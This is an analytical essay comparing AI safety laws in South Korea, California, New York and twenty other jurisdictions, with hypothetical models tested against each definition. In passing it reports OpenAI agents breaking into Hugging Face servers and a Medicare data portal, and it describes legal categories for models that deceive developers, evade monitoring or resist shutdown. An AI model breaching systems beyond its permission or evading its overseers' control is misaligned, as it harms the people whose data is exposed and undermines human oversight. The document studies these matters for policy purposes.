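South Korea, California and New York set a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations for their safety duties on developers, ten times the EU's. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but falls outside the other three laws. Developers can estimate their compute the same way under all of these laws, but each adds its own conditions.

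The California and New York laws matter well beyond their own states. Developers' cooperation is voluntary under the federal action plan, the June 2026 order and the September accord, so their binding American safety duties come from state legislatures.

### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of it promotes the industry. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists 17 articles on developing AI, with titles about training data, start-ups and data centres, and ten on ethics and trust. One of those ten, Article 32, contains the safety duties for what the science ministry calls "high-performance AI". The EU's safety duties had already applied for nearly six months and California's for three weeks, but South Korea may be the first country to have such duties, and officials called them a world first (Jie, 2026).

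Summaries of the Act often mention only the compute threshold, as the law firm Cooley (2026) does. But a system has to meet every condition in the enforcement decree, as the news site Digital Today notes. The software industry association BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, describes three in BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026):

- training used at least 10^26 operations in total;
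- the system uses state-of-the-art technology;
- it risks a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* and a commentary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrongly describe the threshold in operations per second, which measure a computer's speed. The threshold in the decree is a total number of operations.

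The state-of-the-art condition has the same weakness as the British definition of frontier AI, because a model could drop out of the category when competitors overtake it. The condition about serious risk is odder, because Article 32 requires a developer to assess its system's risks only if the system is already risky enough to qualify. A company could decide that its model poses no serious risk and conclude that it doesn't have to assess the risks. In the EU, a company above the threshold has to notify the Commission before it can make that argument.

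A company that meets all three conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science minister. The Act also applies to foreign companies whose AI affects Korean users, and the larger ones must appoint a representative in South Korea.

South Korea's penalties are weak. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is less than the fines reported in Dubai's financial centre. If a company breaches Article 32, the ministry must first order it to stop or correct the violation, and can fine it only for ignoring that order. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so none is likely before late January 2027. For a large AI company, the risk of a public order to withdraw its model is a stronger reason to comply than the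 fine.

### A draft rule on incidents

In August 2026 the ministry was consulting on a notice explaining how to comply with Article 32. According to BSA, a company would have to report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it, describe its initial response within seven days of that report, and explain the cause, the damage and its plans to prevent a recurrence within 15 days. Schwab and colleagues found that neither the Act nor the decree creates a channel for reporting incidents, a gap this would fill.

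BSA wants the ministry to postpone the notice. An expert group that includes BSA began reviewing the Act in March 2026, and BSA expects it to consider whether compute is still a suitable criterion and who should bear the duties. Companies might therefore build procedures for rules that soon change. That is a real drawback, but a reporting procedure would probably still work after most changes to the threshold, and serious incidents could happen during the review.

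BSA's criticism of the definitions is stronger. An incident would include cases where a risk to fundamental rights materialises, and the Korean constitution protects rights as varied as privacy, property and the choice of occupation. A chatbot's false statement about someone might count as an incident. The ministry could then receive so many trivial reports that it overlooks a report of a dangerous incident.

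The notice also covers a company that brings a system into scope by "substantially" modifying it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations and a customer uses another 2 × 10^24 to adapt it. The customer would owe every duty in Article 32, including assessing risks from training it had no part in, and the original developer would owe none. BSA reasonably asks the ministry to limit the customer's duties to the risks its changes create. Such cases would be rare because adapting a model usually takes a tiny share of the original compute, so the original model would have to be just below the threshold.

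BSA is less convincing when it argues that a 24-hour deadline is out of line with foreign laws. California also requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The ministry could keep the short deadline for emergencies and allow more time for other incidents.

### Must a Korean developer test its model?

Schwab and colleagues state in their abstract that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but later in the paper they count Article 30 of the Korean Act as a binding evaluation provision that applies to the company that built the model. They don't reconcile the two statements.

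The abstract is closer to the Korean text. Article 30 is officially titled "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", and much of it concerns government help for companies that want their systems certified. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI must try to obtain certification beforehand. This duty depends on how people use a system rather than on how capable it is. The Act's list of high-impact uses, translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, includes assessing schoolchildren, so a small program that marks homework could be high-impact AI. As the Stimson Center points out, a system can fall into both categories, in which case both sets of duties apply.

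Article 32 is the better candidate for an evaluation provision because it is binding and requires developers to assess risks. Schwab and colleagues classify it under risk assessment instead. It doesn't meet their criterion for an evaluation provision because it doesn't name a test or the abilities a test should measure.

Schwab and colleagues are right about the wording, but their finding makes South Korea look more permissive than it is. A company can hardly judge whether a frontier model might help someone make a weapon without testing the model. If the ministry rejected risk assessments that contained no test results, Article 32 would work much like an evaluation duty. If it accepted a few pages of general assurances, the distinction Schwab and colleagues draw would matter a great deal.

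### Money for AGI, and which results the Act reaches

The Korean government funds advanced AI through programmes separate from these duties. In February 2026, the National AI Strategy Committee and the science ministry published an AI Action Plan for 2026 to 2028, which aims to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. The plan's twelve priorities include next-generation AI technology, Korean models and regulatory reform, but not AGI.

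The science ministry had already used the term when it planned an AGI research programme worth about 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million). Neither the budget heading nor the Act defines AGI, though the Act does define AI, generative AI and high-impact AI. In a separate competition to build a national model, the ministry sets a measurable target of about 95% of the performance of the leading foreign models. That target rises as those models improve, and a model could reach it while falling well short of human ability in some areas.

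Article 32 would apply to the results of these programmes only if they met the same three conditions as any other system, and few are likely to. At the chip speed assumed in the EU calculation, a team with 1,000 chips would need about eight years to perform 10^26 operations, or two years with chips four times as fast. A team that found a way to build AGI with much less computation, which is a sensible aim for a country with less computing power than the United States, would stay below the threshold even though it had built AGI.

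A research institute that built such a system and kept it in the laboratory might be outside the Act altogether, since it defines a developer as someone who develops AI and provides it to others. AI used solely for national defence or security is also exempt. The government could close most of these gaps without amending the Act, by making risk assessment and testing a condition of its grants.

### California: companies must keep their own promises

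California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which is also aimed only at such models.

The law covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The revenue test spares start-ups a lot of paperwork, but it is a poor guide to danger, because a laboratory that had raised billions of dollars to build superintelligence but had no product yet would not count as large.

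The duties centre on "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm has to involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
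- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Like the EU's AI Act, SB 53 doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model is AGI.

Every large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that explains how the company decides whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, how it reduces the risks, when it uses outside evaluators and how it protects model weights from theft. The company must review the framework every year and give reasons for any material change. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments.

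California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. For large developers, this gives legal force to the kind of promise that companies made voluntarily in Seoul. But the law doesn't set risk thresholds or name tests, so a company can limit its obligations by promising little, and public criticism is the main check on a vague framework.

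Unlike China's rules for chatbots, SB 53 also covers models that a company hasn't released. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months.

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, whatever their revenue. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Most kinds of critical safety incident require harm, such as an injury after someone steals a model's weights or after the developer loses control of the model. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which the developer must report even if no harm results, provided the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic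 risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows how narrow these categories are. The agents injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage. They attacked another company's servers, which isn't the same as deceiving their developer, and did so during an evaluation. OpenAI could plausibly have argued that the law did not require a report. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the EU's AI Act that found related gaps, including no duty to report near misses and no way to combine linked incidents that are each too small to report.

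A report also depends on someone inside the company recognising the danger. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing employees who warn the authorities, or colleagues with the power to investigate, about a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. These protections cover only staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who found the same problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

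### New York's shorter deadline

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

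The final version of New York's law uses California's compute threshold and $500 million revenue test, and requires a published safety framework. It drops the prohibition on release and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It keeps a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours after a company determines that an incident has occurred. It also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. The office may prove more important than the difference in deadlines, because the department supervises banks and insurers and is used to demanding documents from large companies.

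| | South Korea | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Further tests | State-of-the-art technology and serious risk | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Revenue above $500 million |
| Central duty | Assess and reduce risks; report results to the minister | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
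| Incident reports | 24 hours, in the draft notice | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | About $20,000, after a grace period | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

None of the three governments approves models before release or sets a level of danger above which a company must stop.

### Washington against the states

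The Trump administration wants a single national policy and regards many state AI laws as an obstacle. Congress has been reluctant to help. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a provision meant to stop states from regulating AI for ten years.

In December 2025 President Trump tried an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. According to the text in the Federal Register (2025), officials had to:

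- set up a task force in the Justice Department whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court;
- publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days;
- withhold certain broadband funds from states with laws on the list, as far as federal law allows;
- consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws;
- draft legislation for Congress that would do the same more broadly.

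Agencies also had to consider whether they could give discretionary grants only to states that agreed not to enforce such laws while they received the money.

The order can't override a state law; only Congress, a court, or an agency using powers granted by Congress can. The order assigned the disclosure standard to the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies and has no clear authority over AI models. The threat to state budgets is more immediate, since a state might repeal its law or not enforce it to protect its broadband money.

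Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination is the only state law that the order names. But the list also had to include laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment's free speech protections. SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law, so it could plausibly be challenged on those grounds. American courts usually let states require companies to publish plain facts, such as ingredients, but a company's opinion about how its model might cause a catastrophe is harder to classify.

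The argument that a state may not regulate commerce beyond its borders looks weaker. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that restricts the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states.

California and New York use the same compute threshold and revenue test in their frontier safety laws, and a company worth many billions of dollars can meet both states' incident deadlines by following the shorter one. SB 53 also allows California to accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports, if one is created. Trump's main practical complaint, that companies face a patchwork of 50 different regimes, is therefore a poor argument against frontier safety laws, though the patchwork could become a serious problem for small firms that sell hiring or lending software across the country.

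A better case for a federal law is that the federal government has classified intelligence about weapons and hacking that California's emergency office lacks, and that a national duty would apply wherever a developer moved. But a law that overrode the states without imposing duties of its own would leave developers with fewer obligations than they have now. The order's instructions for the draft legislation exempt state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and governments' own use of AI, and leave room for other exemptions, but don't mention catastrophic risk.

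The White House sent Congress its recommendations, the National Policy Framework for AI, in March 2026. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is an attempt in Congress to write a national standard. The Congressional Research Service describes it as a discussion draft that would outline frameworks for transparency and assessment and provide for security testing of frontier models. The Service also mentions a separate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment.

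In July 2026 the Great American Act was still a discussion draft, a text that sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Two months later, Roll Call found no consensus in Congress even on mild AI rules. If the draft becomes law, its effect on safety will depend heavily on whether its testing provisions are mandatory ("shall") or optional ("may"), and on whether states can keep stricter rules.

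## What a comparison of twenty jurisdictions found

As far as published estimates show, no South Korean company has trained a model above the 10^26 threshold in the country's decree. Most governments are in the same position, because the most capable models come from the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues examined what twenty such jurisdictions had written about general-purpose AI by 30 July 2026. They found that these governments address much the same subjects, but only 85 of the 382 provisions recorded (22%) are binding, and few of those apply to the companies that build models.

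### How the study works

The sample consists of the EU, France, Germany, Switzerland and the UK in Europe; India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in Asia; Israel and the UAE in the Middle East; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa; Brazil, Chile and Peru; and Australia and Canada. Schwab and colleagues chose them to cover nine regions and to match the languages the team could read, so the percentages describe only these twenty jurisdictions.

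The study included 101 documents that defined general-purpose AI or a narrower class such as generative AI, or that dealt with a risk specific to such models. Any document with provisions on loss of control or on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons qualified. None of the documents came from South Africa, whose government withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026.

To compare definitions, the team split the idea of general-purpose AI into six features:

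- large scale, measured in parameters or training compute;
- the ability to perform a variety of tasks;
- training on vast amounts of unlabelled data;
- use as a foundation for other AI systems;
- advanced performance;
- a potentially high impact because of market reach and risk.

In this scheme, frontier AI is the part of general-purpose AI with the fifth feature.

The team then looked for provisions in four areas, ordered from a model's development to accidents: assessing risks to a whole sector or society; testing the model or checking claims about it; prohibiting certain uses or abilities and watching for breaches; and reporting serious incidents.

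They also recorded a gap as a "confirmed absence" if a researcher had finished the search and an outside expert knew of no further document. This distinguishes a country without a rule from one that nobody has checked. Most of the 205 confirmed absences must refer to single documents that omit an area, because twenty jurisdictions and four areas give only 80 combinations. The country may well cover that area elsewhere.

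The study excludes American and Chinese documents, including California's Senate Bill 53, and everything on defence and national security, where governments often don't publish their rules. The team extracted 471 of its 587 records with help from Claude Opus, an AI model, and a researcher checked each one against the original. The team combined machine translation with expert review for texts in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean, which none of its members read well enough.

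It is also a working paper, and some of its figures disagree. According to the abstract, sixteen jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, but according to the conclusion, fifteen do. The difference may come from Taiwan, which has a provision on evaluation in the summary table but none in the discussion.

### Definitions are most common where they matter least

Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one definition of general-purpose AI or a narrower class. But 15 of the 20 binding documents in the study impose obligations without including such a definition. Nearly half of the other 81 documents, such as strategies and guidance, include one.

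More than two-thirds of the 52 definitions leave out generality, the ability to perform a variety of tasks. Twenty-seven define "generative AI", while eight define "general-purpose AI". Generative AI is easier to define because a drafter can list what it produces, such as text or images. But because Singapore's framework defines AI by output, it covers a small program that makes pictures and would exclude a model with very broad abilities that didn't generate content.

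| Jurisdiction | Definitions | Features covered, out of six | Variety of tasks covered? | Strongest document with a definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 5 | 6 | Yes | Binding law |
| Australia | 6 | 5 | Yes | Binding law |
| Japan | 6 | 4 | Yes | Soft law |
| South Korea | 4 | 4 | No | Binding law |
| India | 3 | 4 | Yes | Strategy |
| UK | 6 | 3 | Yes | Soft law |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | No | Soft law |
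| South Africa | 0 | 0 | No | None |

Each score combines all of a jurisdiction's definitions, so Australia's five features may be spread across six largely unrelated documents. The EU's perfect score is partly circular, because Schwab and colleagues drew the six features partly from its AI Act. Canada scores zero because its only definition describes generative AI by its output. South Korea's definitions omit the variety of tasks, so a very large system that did only one thing could in principle qualify as "high-performance AI".

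Only the EU and South Korea use a compute threshold or a power of designation. In the other fifteen jurisdictions with definitions, a company has to judge whether its product fits a description or makes a certain kind of content.

Including documents that define only generative AI did not create this pattern. When the team removed the twelve documents that qualified only for that reason, which hold 12% of the provisions, the pattern became clearer.

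### What the provisions require

Eleven jurisdictions have at least one provision in all four areas, if EU law is counted for France and Germany. Only five (the EU, the UK, Australia, Japan and Brazil) have more than one in each. These counts are generous because they include proposals. Chile, for instance, has provisions in three areas, all in a bill that has been before its legislature since 2024.

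The 22% figure also overstates how much law applies to developers. The UK's twelve binding provisions are all in two laws, one on online safety and one on crime and policing, and none places a duty on companies that provide general-purpose models.

Of the provisions on risk assessment, 46% make a public authority responsible for it, and fewer than a quarter require anyone to send the results to a named authority. Where there is no such requirement, a company could identify a serious danger and record it as the guidance recommends without sending the report to anyone.

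Evaluation has far more provisions, 136, but only six are binding. Ninety let the organisation that builds or uses the system assess itself. Most provisions specify a kind of test but not what counts as failure. "Human uplift" testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do, appears in only two documents, one from the EU and one from the UK. It is probably the most useful test for judging whether a chatbot would help an amateur make a weapon, because much of the chemistry a model can explain is also in textbooks.

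Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI. Of these, only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute, like most of them, has no power to stop a release.

Among 127 prohibitions, 90 concern a use of AI, 24 an ability and 13 a harmful outcome. An inspector can test for a forbidden ability before release, but can catch a forbidden use only after it happens. More than half of the prohibitions (56%) don't identify anyone to detect breaches, and the gap is wider among absolute bans, 27 of 39 of which have no means of detection. Many of these are in criminal statutes, which rely on complaints and ordinary policing. That works tolerably for faked sexual images, because the victim can go to the police, but it would work badly for a ban on models that resist shutdown, since the first evidence might be a model resisting shutdown.

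Incident reporting is the weakest area. Ten jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, and only three provisions in the study state both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Two are European, and the third applies to Brazilian courts that use generative AI. No jurisdiction has a binding duty to report near misses, and none has a body whose job is to combine reports from different companies. If the same fault appeared in models from three developers, each might report a minor problem, and no official would see that it was a large one.

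### Japan, India and Canada

Japan is the hardest case to assess from documents alone. It has six definitions and 25 provisions, none of them in binding law. But an expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues said that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". As an example, the expert described how the government screened out a telecommunications supplier on security grounds by issuing guidance that never named the company, though everyone knew which one the government meant.

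This informal pressure works best on firms that sell to the Japanese state or need its goodwill. It is unclear how an American developer would respond to it. In *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge*, Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) describe a government that wants Japan to be "the most AI-friendly country in the world". That goal leaves the government less room to pressure AI companies. They also point out that the AI promotion bill, which Japan's lower house passed in April 2025, has no sanctions beyond publicly naming developers and users who infringe human rights.

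The study includes only one binding document from India, a set of 2026 rules for online intermediaries such as social media companies. Intermediaries must report material connected with certain crimes, and they lose their legal protection if they fail to act. India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025, which are part of its national strategy, address loss of control by asking for human approval before an AI system takes a critical action on its own. This request is specific enough for an engineer to build into a product, unlike the broad wishes for human control in many other documents.

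India is also the only country in the sample that deliberately leaves out penalties. Its guidelines keep a planned national database of AI incidents separate from punishment, and a committee of the Reserve Bank of India recommended "a tolerant, good-faith approach to encourage timely disclosure" by financial firms. This makes sense because companies hide mistakes that could cost them money. But it works only if companies have some reason to report, and a voluntary scheme is likely to miss the most embarrassing incidents. India does have a faster channel for cybersecurity incidents, with a six-hour deadline that now covers attacks carried out with AI.

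Canada attaches less to its definition than any of the others. The Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* ("AI for All") of June 2026 came with more than C$2 billion in spending, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026). Its aims are close to those of the Gulf strategies. The government wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12%, and up to 250,000 new jobs and a world-leading supercomputer by 2031. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the strategy as helping to fill the gap left when a comprehensive AI bill failed to pass.

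Safety is the first of six pillars in Canada's strategy, and the government promises modern privacy and online safety laws and stronger national safety capabilities. But it justifies them mainly as a way to increase adoption, since people won't use AI they don't trust. It cites a survey in which half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, and treats this as a problem of low trust and poor training. That may be correct for people who have never used a chatbot, but it doesn't address the concerns of those who are worried because they have read about loss of control.

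The strategy calls Canada home to "one of only a handful of frontier model companies in the world", presumably meaning Cohere, the model developer it names elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues use California's 10^26 threshold, which puts Cohere below the frontier. Both descriptions are defensible because the strategy neither defines "frontier" nor attaches any consequence to it. Canadian officials might be more hesitant to use the label if frontier developers had to submit their models for testing.

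### Australia changes course

Australia has 45 provisions in the study, more than any other jurisdiction outside the EU, but its government spent most of 2025 and early 2026 moving away from an AI law. The government consulted on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings in 2024, then dropped them in its National AI Plan of December 2025. According to MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, it instead continued to rely on existing laws, such as privacy and consumer protection laws. In the plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, the government promises only that it "continues to assess the suitability of existing laws".

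ADM+S's *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, a commentary from a research centre on automated decision-making, calls this a "wait and see" approach and criticises it for leaving courts, agencies and businesses to work out how old laws apply. A reasonable defence was that existing regulators know their industries and most harm from AI, such as fraud, is already illegal.

The government's vocabulary suited this policy. In its response to a Senate inquiry in April 2026, the Australian Government (2026) called AI "a powerful general-purpose technology", comparable to electricity and the internet. "General-purpose" there describes AI as a whole and doesn't single out a group of developers to regulate, whereas in the EU's AI Act it identifies a class of models whose makers have duties.

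By mid-2026 Australia's policy was shifting, as Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reports. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted new laws on data centres and national coordination of AI rules, while remaining "serious about attracting frontier AI investment". Australians then learned that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June, and that the government had not found out until September. In Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), Albanese describes the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable".

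The rules in the study would have done little about it. The strictest questions are in New South Wales's 2026 assessment framework, which state agencies must use to check whether a system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows deception or self-preservation. The requirement covers only systems the agencies adopt themselves, and none had bought OpenAI's agent. Australia's incident-reporting provisions for model developers are only guidance, so no AI-specific rule required OpenAI to tell the government sooner.

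On 10 November 2026, after the study had closed, the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator and mandatory obligations for developers, under proposed legislation on AI standards (Dundas Lawyers' *Artificial intelligence law* summarises the statement). A committee was due to report 20 days later on many subjects, including whether existing laws were adequate. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes that review. The obligations are so far only a proposal.

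### Two earlier comparisons

In a study separate from the twenty-jurisdiction comparison, Koundouri and colleagues examined official documents from eleven countries and the EU and reported that none of them addresses AGI. They suggest that lawmakers either think their present laws are adequate or expect to write special ones only once AGI exists.

The claim is wrong as it stands, because the researchers' own list of documents includes Russia's 2019 decree, which describes "universal (strong)" AI with human-like abilities. They may have missed it because their main method was to count ten words, including "risk", "safe" and "ethic", none of which concerns general intelligence. Russia is also missing from the table of results for that count. In their conclusions, they write more narrowly that the term AGI does not appear in the laws. That could be literally true of the Russian text, depending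 on the translation, but a decree can address general intelligence without using that term.

Other counterexamples are in documents the comparison did not cover. For Britain, it used the 2025 action plan and a private member's bill, but not the 2021 strategy, which has a sentence on non-aligned AGI. For China, it used regulations on algorithms and generative AI, but not the development plans that mention 通用人工智能. The selection leans towards rules, so the findings are roughly what one would expect, since governments mention AGI in strategies and plans but regulate other things.

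They are also somewhat reassured that academic papers on AI law have been increasing faster than papers on AGI. I would not put much weight on this. They fitted the last ten years of papers on AI law with a fifth-degree polynomial, which has six adjustable coefficients for ten data points and would follow almost any curve closely. The number of papers on AI law also doesn't measure how much law has been passed.

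*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) compared governments' stated objectives with the policy instruments they chose. Economic competitiveness was an objective in 95% of the national strategies examined, and ethical or responsible AI in 85%. Governments usually connected competitiveness to research funding, but the most common mismatch was an ethical objective with no policy instrument to carry it out, or only a vaguely described one.

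The exact percentages need some caution. The paper describes its sample as "15-20" strategies but lists 20, and a figure such as the 68% that link ethics to regulation can't be a share of 20. The strategies also date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT. Still, the later study fits well with the general finding that governments included safety in their documents before they had decided what anyone should do about it.

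### Why so few duties reach developers

Binding documents define general-purpose AI less often than non-binding ones do (5 out of 20, against 37 out of 81), which doesn't support vague definitions as a general explanation for why rules are hard to enforce. A regulator does need to know what a rule covers, but a duty can identify the people it binds without defining the technology. Brazil's judicial council can give orders to courts, and a central bank can write to the banks on its register, without defining a foundation model.

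A definition is necessary when the duty falls on whoever builds a certain kind of model. The EU and South Korea, the only two jurisdictions that tie a duty to a property of the model itself, both had to write one. But it is probably mostly the intention to impose duties that leads to careful definitions, rather than the reverse. Legislators who intend to fine developers have to define them carefully, while others can copy a sentence from elsewhere. A definition achieves little alone, as in the Emirati white paper, which defines general AI but requires nothing.

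The other explanation is that these governments have no frontier developer to regulate, so they write rules for the people they can reach. This explains why so many provisions concern banks, courts, online platforms and government purchasing. It can't explain the differences within the sample, however, because Schwab and colleagues selected all twenty jurisdictions for having no such developer. The EU, for example, has fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, while Japan has none.

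The explanation doesn't hold beyond the sample either. California imposes binding rules on the frontier developers it hosts, but the US federal government asks the same companies to comply voluntarily. China has strong regulators and leading developers, yet it still bases its security assessments on influence over the public. Canada is perhaps the best test of motive. Its government believes it has a frontier company, but the Canadian expert in the study expected no general AI law because the priority was commercialisation. A government with a frontier company seems to have as much reason to avoid regulation as one without.

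Schwab and colleagues prefer a third explanation, which they offer as a hypothesis. Nearly four in five of the 144 public bodies in their data existed before they had anything to do with AI, and such bodies write rules for the organisations they already supervise. This would explain why both definitions and developer duties are missing. A bank supervisor, for example, already has a list of banks, so it needs no test for which models count, and it doesn't supervise developers such as OpenAI.

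It is the most convincing of the three, but it leaves out political choice. Governments have created new bodies for AI, including the evaluation institutes, and then decided not to give them powers. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted bills that would impose demanding duties on developers. None has passed, more because the bills lacked majority support than because the countries lacked a definition or an institution. In Chile, academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed the government's text at public hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

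Australia's shift in November fits that reading. The country still had no frontier developer and its definitions were no better, but the public had learned that a foreign company's agent had been inside a Medicare portal. If the government legislates, it can choose from six existing definitions. The only binding one is in an online safety standard for suppliers of internet services, so the drafters will need a new test for which developers the law covers.

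## Three example models under each definition

Suppose three companies in California have each built an AI model that can chat, write and program. Model A's developer, a small firm, trained it on a larger model's answers, using 8 × 10^24 operations. Model A is unremarkable at most things but among the best in the world at finding flaws in software, and a few hundred software companies pay for it. Model B took 5 × 10^25 operations to train and is on sale to the public worldwide. Model C took 4 × 10^26 and is the strongest model in existence, but only its developer's own staff use it, mostly to write code and run experiments for the next model. The developers of B and C each earn several billion dollars a year.

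The table shows how the laws, policies and bills apply to these models in December 2026.

| Text | Model A | Model B | Model C | What the developer owes | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Light duties only | Yes | Disputed | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | European Commission |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | No | No | Probably not until release | Risk assessment and incident response | Science ministry |
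| California's SB 53 | No | No | Yes | Safety framework, reports on internal use and incidents | Attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | No | Yes, if it has a link to New York | Much the same, plus registration | Attorney general, while the Department of Financial Services handles registration and reports |
| China's Interim Measures | No | Yes, if the Chinese public can use it | No | Security assessment and filing | Cyberspace Administration |
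| Dubai financial centre's Regulation 10 | If a firm there uses it on personal data | If a firm there uses it on personal data | No | Little, since most duties fall on users | The centre's data regulator |
| Russia's law on large models | Perhaps | Probably | Probably | Nothing, unless it wants sensitive state work | Russian government |
| US order of June 2026 | Probably | Unknown | Probably | Nothing | Nobody |
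| US "Super Intelligence" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing | Nobody |
| UK's "frontier AI" | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes | Nothing | Nobody |
| World Internet Conference's "frontier AI" | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Nothing | Nobody |
| China's 通用人工智能 | Depends on the translation | Depends on the translation | Depends on the translation | Nothing | Nobody |
| Russia's "strong" AI | No | Doubtful | Perhaps | Nothing | Nobody |
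| UAE's "general AI" | No | No | No | Nothing | Nobody |
| OpenAI's AGI | No | Doubtful | Perhaps | Nothing | Nobody |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No | No | Yes | Government testing | Energy Department, if it passes |
| Sanders–Casar bill, pause | No | Yes | Yes | A halt to development | A new department, if it passes |
| Sanders–Casar bill, ban | No | Doubtful | Perhaps | Destruction of the model | A new department, if it passes |
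| Biden's order (revoked) | No | No | Yes | Reports on training, security and tests | Nobody since January 2025 |

### Model A: dangerous and almost free of duties

Model A has the ability that worried governments most in 2026, yet no binding safety duty applies to it. In the EU, its developer has only the light duties that apply to every general-purpose model. The European Commission could designate Model A as posing systemic risk, but the criteria favour models with broad abilities and wide reach, which Model A lacks.

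The June order is the only text now in force that bases coverage on what Model A does well. Model A would probably pass the classified threshold, but its developer may decline to lend it to the government or may never ask for a determination.

How the firm trained Model A could change the model's status under the European Act. The Act's preamble counts the computing that a developer uses to generate artificial training data. Suppose that the 8 × 10^24 figure leaves this out, and that the firm ran the larger model itself. If that model has 500 billion active parameters, writing one token takes about 2 × 5 × 10^11 = 10^12 operations. Two trillion tokens of answers would add 2 × 10^24 operations and bring Model A to 10^25. Slightly more practice material would put it above the threshold, and the firm would owe all four safety duties. A firm that bought the same answers from another company could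 argue that the operations weren't its own, so its identical model might stay below the threshold.

The World Internet Conference's definition does include Model A, because it covers models that lead in a specialised domain. No duty follows from it.

### Model B: a Californian model that answers to Brussels

Model B falls between the European threshold of 10^25 operations and the Californian one of 10^26, so its developer has the full set of safety duties in the EU but none in its home state of California. It has none in South Korea either. China requires a security assessment because the public can use Model B and the model could influence public opinion, so a much weaker model that met those two conditions would need the same assessment.

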